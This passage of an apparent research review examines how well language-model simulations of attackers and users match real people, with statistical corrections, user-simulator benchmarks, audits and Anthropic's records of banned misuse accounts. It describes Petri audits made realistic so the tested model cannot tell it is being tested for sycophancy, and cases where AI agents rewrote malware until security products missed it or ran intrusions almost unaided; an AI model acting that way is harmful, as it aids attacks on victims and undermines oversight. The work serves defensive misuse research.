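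A simulated attacker described as an impatient novice will probably behave like a stereotypical one, while real novices include people who lose interest after a minute and a few who keep going for a month. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar stereotyping in 554,940 simulated sets of musical tastes, which exaggerated the differences between men and women and between racial groups.

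Suppose real attackers spend an average of 10 hours on a project, with a standard deviation of 5 hours, and their times follow a bell curve. If an attack takes 20 hours, about 2.3% of them will persist long enough. Suppose a simulation gets the average right but keeps only 24% of the standard deviation, or 1.2 hours. Twenty hours is then more than eight standard deviations above the average, so practically no simulated attacker works that long. If only people who reach 20 hours do harm, a risk estimate based on the simulation would show almost no risk.

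The loss was smaller in the European study, where GPT-5-mini kept an average of 62% of the human variance (the square of the standard deviation). On some questions, both models' answers varied more than people's. The richer personas may explain part of the difference from Singapore, though the questions and models were different too. But even with 62% of the variance, only 0.5% of the attackers in the example would reach 20 hours, less than a quarter of the true share. Real effort may also be much more uneven than a bell curve, as it was among the Crucible players, and the average would then be a poor guide to the effort of the most persistent people.

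### Wrong combinations of answers

Answers can have the right average and the right spread and still belong to people who don't exist. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare whole respondents instead of single questions. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point and find the simulated respondent closest to it. They repeat this for every person and take the 95th percentile of the distances, so that the measure reflects people whom the simulation covers badly. Dividing by the same figure for distances between people gives the respondent coverage gap:

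$$\mathrm{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{human}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the human population as well as another group of real people would. Kumagae and Kaneko checked this with separate groups of people and got a score of 1.00.

They tested six models on two surveys of Americans. For comparison, they built artificial respondents by drawing each answer at random, at the rate people gave it, regardless of the respondent's other answers. One of these might favour banning abortion and also call it always justifiable. Their final comparison was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces both the human answer rates and the links between pairs of questions.

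| Source of respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's answers adjusted to human rates | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Answers drawn separately at human rates | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Under the main settings, every language model did worse than the respondents with randomly combined answers. The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. The language models got similar help when their answers to each question were adjusted to match the human rates, but they still did worse than the copula. Larger models and longer prompts narrowed the gap in most tests, but no language model beat the copula in any setting.

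The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B simulated respondents who resembled typical people but missed unusual ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B produced combinations of answers far from those of any real respondent. Simulating more respondents improved the results only slowly. The three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

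Attackers who are both skilled and persistent may be the most dangerous. If 10% of 10,000 attackers are skilled and 10% are persistent, about 100 have both traits when the traits are unrelated, and 500 do when half of the skilled attackers are persistent. A simulation could therefore get both percentages right and still underestimate the number of attackers with both traits by a factor of five. It could also overestimate that number. The simulated answers in Suchecki and Florès's experiment were more closely linked across questions than people's answers were, and a model that tends to portray skilled attackers as persistent might produce too many who are both.

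### Whether assistant training is to blame

Most of the recent tests used models that developers had trained to be helpful assistants. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that this training causes much of the failure to imitate respondents. A base model, which has not yet had this training, has learned to continue text by a huge number of different writers, and assistant training suppresses much of this breadth and ambiguity. Kang has base models write long life stories in answer to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", matches the stories to the demographics of a real population, and has the models answer surveys as the people in them. On Pew Research Center surveys, the resulting answers were closer to human answers than those from earlier ways of writing personas.

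The argument is plausible, and it fits the early success of GPT-3, which had no assistant training in the version Argyle and colleagues used. It may apply even more to simulated attackers, because assistant training also discourages models from helping with crime. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this training directly by comparing versions of six open models with and without it. But the best setup in Cummins's second study used GPT-3.5, an assistant, and its pattern of links between answers correlated more strongly with the human pattern than the original GPT-3's did. A base model is worth trying for a simulated attacker, but researchers would still have to check it against real attackers.

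### Correcting a simulation with real cases

A simulation can be badly wrong and still be useful if researchers know how large the error is. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* lists the statistical power of combining human and simulated subjects as one of the attractions of simulation. To combine them, researchers run a large simulation, compare a small part of it with real people, and correct all the results by the average difference.

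Suppose we want to know how many attackers give up after one refusal. Let $Y$ be 1 if a real attacker gives up and 0 if they carry on. Let $f$ be the same for a simulated attacker built from a description of that person and their situation. For each case, $Y=f+(Y-f)$. Taking averages over all attackers gives

$$E[Y]=E[f]+E[Y-f]$$

Researchers can estimate the first term cheaply, by running a large number $N$ of simulated attackers. For the second they need real cases, but perhaps only a small number $n$. For each one, they build a simulated attacker in exactly the same way as the others, put it in the same situation and record both outcomes. The estimate is

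$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It doesn't assume that the simulation is accurate, since the second term removes the average error.

In an invented example, 20% of 5,000 simulated attackers give up after one refusal. In 100 matched real cases, 55% of the people gave up, compared with 24% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation therefore understates giving up by 31 percentage points, and adding these to the original 20% gives a corrected figure of 51%. Without the correction, a developer would expect 80% of attackers to continue after a refusal, instead of 49%.

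### The sampling error of the corrected figure

If researchers draw the two groups independently, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}}$$

The large simulation contributes almost nothing to the error: $0.2\times0.8/5000$ is 0.000032. Nearly all of it comes from the 100 real cases, and depends on how often the real and simulated attackers agree case by case. The overall rates don't settle this. At best, all 24 simulated attackers who gave up correspond to real people who also gave up. The gap $Y-f$ is then 1 in 31 cases and 0 in the other 69, so its variance is $0.31-0.31^2$, or about 0.214. The standard error is

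$$\sqrt{0.000032+\frac{0.214}{100}}\approx0.047$$

This gives an estimate of 51%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 60%. If the simulation predicts which individuals will give up no better than chance, the interval widens to between 38% and 64%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real cases alone | 55% | ±9.8 points |
| Corrected simulation, best possible agreement | 51% | ±9.1 points |
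| Corrected simulation, correlation of 0.28 with real cases | 51% | ±11.0 points |
| Corrected simulation, no correlation with real cases | 51% | ±12.9 points |

A developer with 100 real cases could also ignore the simulation and report 55%. The corrected figure is more precise than this only if the correlation between real and simulated attackers is above about 0.44. The highest correlation that survey models reached in Suchecki and Florès's experiment was 0.28. With a correlation that low, adding 5,000 simulated attackers in this way makes the estimate less precise.

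Researchers can avoid this loss by giving the simulation less weight. They start with the real average and add only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the two simulated averages:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda=\bar{Y}+\lambda(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. With a correlation of 0.28, the best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.32. The estimate becomes 54%, with a margin of 9.4 points. About 108 real cases would give the same margin without any simulation, so the 5,000 simulated attackers add about as much precision as eight real ones would. A small human sample can correct a large simulated one, but the result will be much more precise than the human sample alone only if the simulation predicts individuals well.

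The correction also fixes only the figure researchers apply it to. Kumagae and Kaneko's adjusted models gave the right answers to each question, but the simulated respondents still didn't match real ones. Rare attackers are especially hard to correct for. If one attacker in 100 will persist for months, a random sample of 100 real cases has a 37% chance of including no such attacker.

### When the real cases are unrepresentative

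All these margins are valid only if the average gap in the matched cases is the same, apart from chance, as the gap among attackers in general. This may well not be true of records of misuse, since someone who makes one request and leaves is easier to miss than someone who tries for a week.

Suppose there are 1,400 real attackers, of whom 1,100 (79%) give up after one refusal and 300 carry on. The developer detects 5% of those who give up (55) and 15% of those who carry on (45). These are the 100 real cases in the example, with their 55% rate of giving up. The corrected estimate is still 51%, which is 28 points too low, and even the widest interval in the table excludes the true rate. The simulation's real error is 59 points, but the error estimated from the recorded cases is only 31.

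Collecting more cases in the same way would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong figure. If the developer knew it was three times as likely to detect people who carried on as people who gave up, it could count each person who gave up three times. That would make 165 who gave up and 45 who carried on, which recovers the true 79%. But the developer would need some evidence about the attackers it had failed to detect to learn that ratio.

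## How well language models imitate users in conversation and in security decisions

Someone who misuses a chatbot has to react to its answers, which a survey doesn't test. The largest comparisons of real and simulated people in conversation come from tests of customer-service agents. Like someone misusing a chatbot, the people in these tests had to explain what they wanted and respond when the system got it wrong, though they weren't trying to do harm.

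### Easier customers

In τ-bench, a test of AI agents, an agent works for an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. The customer has a written goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how 451 recruited people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 of these tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

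The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to how simulated customers talk. When the agent asked one person for a name and postcode, the person replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the task took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person kept repeating "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to a booking for a different trip.

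A simulated attacker with these habits would explain exactly what it needed, which would help the system under test produce something useful. It might also be more open about its purpose and so get more refusals. The attack success rate could therefore be too high or too low.

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores from 0 to 100 into a User-Sim Index:

$$\mathrm{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+\mathrm{Eval}}{6}$$

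The four $D$ scores cover how customers communicate, how much information they give, how they ask for clarification and make themselves clear, and how they react to errors. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers across groups of similarly difficult tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

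Each $D$ score averages several measures. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives $2\times15.3/(49.0+15.3)\times100$, or about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek scored 87.6 for reactions to errors, close to the human 93.5, but only 45.1 for communication style, where people scored 87.4. Reactions matter more than politeness for a simulated attacker, so the index's equal weights may not suit that purpose. The reaction score is also rather crude, because it counts words and phrases such as "useless" and "on second thought" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

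Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it worse at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, its overall index of similarity to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%, but its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human share of 6%.

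The human customers were also paid to play a role, so they can't show when people with their own goals would give up, and neither can a paid red team.

### A better fit for some people than others

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, showed how much an agent's success rate can depend on which model simulates the user. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

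They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks, which the researchers had sorted into six difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

With Americans, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and its success rate at each level differed from the simulated one by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where it failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task would fail five times in a row 59% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap on tasks where the agent succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of attempts with people.

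The simulation's fit also depended on how people spoke. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was also lower with the Black participants (39.4%) than with the white participants (50.6%). Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and Black Americans.

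Prompts that reduced the gap for one group could increase it for another. Making the simulated customer less polite reduced the gap by 4.9 points for Black Americans but increased it by 2.4 points for white Americans. Giving the customer an Indian name and city reduced the gap for Indians by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the gap for Kenyans by 8.6 points. A developer who adjusts a simulated attacker to match misuse from one country therefore can't assume it will match misuse from elsewhere.

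Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of those with real people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. If attackers behave like these real users, many of their attempts will fail because they leave out a detail or misunderstand an answer. Simulated attackers that make fewer of these mistakes could lead researchers to overestimate how much real attackers achieve, even if the simulation predicts refusals correctly.

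### Profiles from real conversations

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic by copying the habits of particular people. It built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and AI chatbots. Each profile has up to 15 instructions about how the person writes, with examples from their messages. One instruction is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". Profiles also include details such as age, education and occupation, where the person mentioned them or a model could infer them.

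The researchers tested the profiles on 600 conversations. GPT-4o imitated each user, with or without that user's profile, while pursuing the same goal. A GPT-4o judge then decided whether the simulated and real conversations matched in five respects. Without profiles, only 6% to 8% matched in personality, writing style, information sharing or pacing. The simulator wrote polished, formal messages whichever user it was imitating. Technical knowledge matched in 93% of cases.

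Profiles raised the average across all five from 24.2% to 45.3%. Excluding technical knowledge, which had little room to improve, the average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. Writing style remained the hardest to copy, at 26.2%.

Profiles may help less on new conversations than they did in this test. Zhu and colleagues removed examples taken from the conversation being tested, but kept the instructions. For people with only one conversation, GPT-4o had written those instructions from the conversation the simulator then had to match. A developer with profiles of banned users would want to predict their next attempts, which is harder.

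Models can also exaggerate hand-written descriptions of emotions, a different problem that Zhu and colleagues call Directive Amplification. τ-bench's original instructions include descriptions such as "You are extremely distraught." Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such directives and 514 without them. Telling a model to play a ruthless or desperate attacker could similarly produce a caricature, and two models could exaggerate the same persona by very different amounts.

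A persona's style can also interfere with its goal. One task required the customer to insist on a refund five times before giving up, but with a hesitant person's profile, the simulator agreed to a cancellation on the first attempt. Real profiles lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. This average effect is uncertain because the results for a given simulator typically varied by 6 to 8 points depending on which profiles it happened to receive.

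More detailed personas don't always make simulated users more realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulations of the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task.

Further training may work better than prompts. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, tried several prompts, including one with examples of real users' short messages. A classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions with an AUC of at least 0.85. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random simulated session as more artificial than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Further training closed the gap. But training does not guarantee realism. The four specialised user simulators that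 Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, well below the best general-purpose models.

### Disagreement and walking away

A simulated attacker also has to respond realistically when a chatbot objects. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, as the simulated user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

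Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After challenges, it pushed back 21% of the time when a judge model rated the assistant's position correct and 49% when the judge rated it incorrect. People pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

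Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations did little to change this pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement more as people did, but pushed back far too often, after 50% and 43% of challenges respectively. Most WildChat users aren't attackers, but the result suggests that a simulated attacker might accept a refusal because it is justified, even though that would give a real attacker no reason to stop.

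*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared real and simulated customer messages in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were free to leave, and 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified the real and simulated versions. Among people who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up a purchase. The simulated messages matched the real ones much more closely for people who eventually paid.

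Even a perfect simulator could show some of this gap, because it has no information about who will eventually pay. Suppose customers all hear the same sales pitch. Half say "not now" and never pay, while the other half ask about the price and later pay. A perfect simulator would say "not now" half the time. If we compared it only with the people who never paid, all of whom said "not now", it would seem to understate resistance by half.

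The simulator's overall tilt towards buying is better evidence that it was unrealistic than the difference between buyers and non-buyers, which even a perfect simulator could show. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the tilt by about four-fifths. Chen argues that the instruction failed, since the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, but it may have helped more than Chen concludes.

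### Security and privacy decisions

SP-ABCBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests how well models reproduce people's decisions about security and privacy. It has 30 tests drawn from 15 studies of people. Four tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 cover relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing information.

In most behaviour tests, simulated participants read one of two versions of a situation and choose what to do. For example, in one of the original studies, real people disclosed more sensitive information in a casual online quiz than in a professional-looking survey, and the test checks whether simulated participants do the same.

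Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 50.4, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too rational to imitate people's everyday security decisions.

The behaviour scores need careful reading. Let $r$ be the rate of the behaviour in the condition where people showed more of it, divided by its rate in the other condition. For positive $r$, the score before multiplying by 100 is

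$$s=\begin{cases}0.5r & \text{if } r\le 1\\[4pt] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{\ln(\min(r,100))}{\ln 100} & \text{if } r>1\end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of simulated people disclose information in the casual quiz and 50% do in the professional survey. Then $r=1.4$ and

$$s=0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.336}{4.605}\approx0.537$$

That is about 54 out of 100. No effect scores 50, and a ratio of 0.8, an effect in the wrong direction, scores 40.

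The formula uses only the direction of the effect in the human study, not its size. If the human ratio was also 1.4, a simulation that reproduced it exactly would score 54, while one with a ratio of 100 would score 100. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests, which require a ratio of more than 63. People seldom react that strongly to a change in wording or layout, so these scores may reflect exaggeration more than accuracy. The median behaviour score was 51.5, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.15, so in at least half of the results simulated people either barely reacted to the change or reacted in the wrong direction. The attitude tests do compare simulated scores with human ones, and models did better on them, averaging 66.

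Li and colleagues also tested a prompt, based on bounded rationality, that told models people make "quick, intuitive judgments that balance benefit, trust, effort, and risk". Across four models, it raised the overall score by an average of 2.55 points and the behaviour score by 3.05. Because of how the behaviour score is calculated, its increase means that simulated people reacted more strongly in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount.

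The prompt changed explanations more than decisions. In a test about disclosing sensitive information, adding the prompt raised the number of explanations containing the word "benefit" from 13 to 61 out of 100, but the number of simulated people who refused to disclose rose only from 79 to 90. Similarly, a simulated attacker that talks about saving effort may not give up any sooner.

Adding relevant details to a persona slightly improved behaviour scores but made attitudes too uniform. When personas described privacy habits related to the questionnaire, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the most cautious answer about shredding documents, compared with 461 when personas gave more general descriptions of attitudes to security and privacy.

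The benchmark simulates ordinary users protecting their own information, so its results are indirect evidence about attackers and more relevant to simulating the victims of misuse. Li and colleagues found that simulated people often applied security rules too strictly. If simulated recipients of phishing emails did the same, they would fall for fewer scams than real people, and the simulation would understate the harm. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses data from five studies to test a harder task, predicting individual users' privacy choices.

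### Realistic messages in unrealistic audits

Petri is an open-source program in which one model plays a user and tests another for bad behaviour over many turns. If the model under test detects that the user is artificial, it may behave differently than with a real person. Researchers therefore gave Petri a tool for writing more realistic messages, using a base model that had been given many real WildChat prompts paired with short descriptions. Petri could describe a message and choose from several versions.

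The researchers ran 10 audits in each of five scenarios that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. A judge model saw an audit alongside a real conversation and had to pick out the audit. When the judge saw only the opening messages, the tool raised its error rate from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the judge saw whole conversations, the tool did not raise the error rate.

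The judge's explanations suggest why. With the tool, they cited unrealistic user messages less often, but they still cited the harmful scenarios and the way the conversations escalated. Harm is weak evidence of an artificial user, because the explanations also cited it when the judge misclassified real conversations as audits. They rarely cited the way those real conversations developed, so unnatural escalation is probably a better sign.

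A judge that treats harmful requests as signs of a test may label real misuse as fake, so its ratings are a poor measure of how realistic simulated attackers are. Copying the wording of individual requests from banned accounts is also unlikely to be enough to make these attackers realistic. Researchers would also need to copy the order in which people make requests, including the detours and the points where they stop.

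## What records of real misuse show

To check a simulated attacker against real ones, researchers need records of what real attackers did, and every set of records leaves some attackers out. An AI developer's list of banned accounts covers people who used its models and attracted its attention. Posts on crime forums cover people who discuss crime where strangers can read it. Government warnings about cyberattacks cover cases that victims noticed and reported. None of these records would include someone who uses an open model on their own computer to write threatening messages and tells nobody.

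The records also document different things. A banned account shows what a person asked a model to do, a forum post shows what a person chose to tell others, and an incident report shows what happened to a victim.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The sample leaves out accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail about what the person had done. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of the techniques that cyberattackers use.

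This produced 13,873 observed actions, an average of 16.7 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques. Since the two figures are close, each observation is probably one technique counted once per account, however often the person asked for it. The data therefore show the range of help people wanted from Claude, but not how many messages they sent or how they responded to refusals.

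Most accounts used Claude to prepare for an attack:

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for evading defences | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are much less likely to use a model for live decisions once they are inside. But someone who wrote malware with Claude and then explored a victim's network by hand, or with another company's model, would leave the same record as someone who wrote malware with Claude and never attacked anybody.

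About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. A simulated attacker that only exchanges messages with a chatbot resembles a minority of these people. The true share may be lower, because the researchers selected accounts for their detail, and coding sessions probably leave more technical detail than chats do. This selection probably also excluded most people who made one request, were refused and left.

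### Skill and risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the person's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Many traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware still gets a substantial score when there is no known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is, and the researchers state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

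A person's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Skill also had little to do with the number of techniques a person used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled people and 20 for the most skilled. On this evidence, it would be unrealistic to give a simulated novice far fewer techniques than a simulated expert.

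However, the way accounts enter the records could weaken the link between skill and risk. In this invented population of 1,000 attackers, unskilled people attract attention mainly when they do something dangerous:

| Attackers | Number | Chance of entering the records | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, low risk | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Unskilled, high risk | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Skilled, low risk | 100 | 50% | 50 |
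| Skilled, high risk | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the whole population, 12.5% of unskilled attackers and 50% of skilled ones are high risk. In the records, those shares are 42% and 50%. The correlation between skill and risk falls from 0.38 to 0.08, although the attackers themselves haven't changed. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this affected the data on the 832 accounts, but a crude and fairly harmless request is the sort of case that would leave too little detail to include.

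The most widely quoted result is that accounts became riskier. In the first six months, 33.5% scored as medium risk or higher, and in the second six months 56.1% did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. To see how much it could explain, let $H$ and $L$ be the true numbers of higher-risk and low-risk attackers, and let $d_H$ and $d_L$ be the chances that each kind enters the records. Then

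$$\frac{\text{recorded higher-risk accounts}}{\text{recorded low-risk accounts}}=\frac{H}{L}\times\frac{d_H}{d_L}$$

The ratio on the left rose from 0.50 to 1.28. If the attackers stayed the same, $d_H/d_L$ must have risen to about 2.5 times its earlier value in six months. That would be a large change in detection, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But if $d_H/d_L$ grew by half, that alone would raise the recorded share from 33.5% to 43%, about two-fifths of the increase.

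The techniques shifted too. Account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that attackers are using AI later in their attacks. But the same shift would appear if detectors had become better at spotting live intrusions.

Counting techniques also fails to show why the most serious case was dangerous. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that later received the maximum score of 100. Its operators used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. They stood out because they built software around Claude Code that let it run commands, choose its next steps and move from one stage of an attack to the next with little human help. ATT&CK has no category for this. A simulated attacker could use the typical techniques and still not reproduce the most dangerous behaviour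 if the experimenter gives it no way to link them.

### Anthropic's most notable cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on the answers of another company's model). Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. They are more useful for testing whether a simulation covers the full range of attackers.

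Some of the hackers gave AI agents a lot of independence. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software company and stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

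The fraud cases include a network of fake dating apps and an online shop for stolen payment cards that showed buyers a map of the victims' addresses. A Russian-speaking actor built a system that opened verified accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces, using commercial services to solve the tests meant to keep out bots. Another group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but gave customers a different model and stole their login details.

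In the surveillance cases, people used Claude to help build systems to identify and monitor dissidents. A hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media took about 140,000 records, some of which contained people's political opinions, and built a search engine for exposing personal information. Anthropic also names state propaganda institutions among the actors it disrupted.

A language model that relies on stereotypes, as models did in the survey experiments, would probably seldom invent people with the combinations of traits that several of these attackers had. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Another attacker, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

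The cases also show that an account does not reliably identify a person. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with the owners' own. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes another example from the same report. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was tracking a person, and the forwarded data included surveillance footage of that person. Banning the account that sent the request would not have banned that user from any service.

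Anthropic concludes from these cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Small groups clearly did things that used to need many skilled people. But some of the attackers had considerable skill. The hacktivist, for example, built a custom scanner and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, with Claude's help. More importantly, we can't tell from a collection of notable operations how many unskilled people tried something similar and failed.

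### What people say on forums

Failures are easier to find on forums, where people complain about them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Their main sample has 97,895 threads started between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

That count includes discussions that weren't about AI crime, because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single matching post was enough to include a thread. The researchers used a language model to look for threads about "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain instructions) and AI-assisted hacking, and it classified 97.3% of the sample as "other". They then read 3,203 threads closely, and one researcher went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

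The sampling method greatly affected which uses appeared. Threads that the language model selected were long, detailed and mostly about coding. Hughes and colleagues found that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because the random and topic-based samples contained other uses that were much more common. A developer who has a model pick out misuse from chat logs could get a similarly misleading picture, with many examples of whatever the prompt described.

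Forum members showed plenty of interest in AI but had much less success using it. Many asked for free access to "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as having no restrictions. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices learned much from these products or built working tools with them. The apparent developers of one product closed it and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

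People who could already program found ordinary chatbots useful, mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or how to ask for a repair. Coding was also seldom their main obstacle, since most cybercriminals use scripts others have written. AI made more difference in activities that people were already automating on a large scale, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

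The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. From January 2026, many forum members started using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were also doing. They still used it mainly for generic software, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is based on a smaller and more relevant set of threads. The researchers searched a security company's database, which returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and kept 163. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

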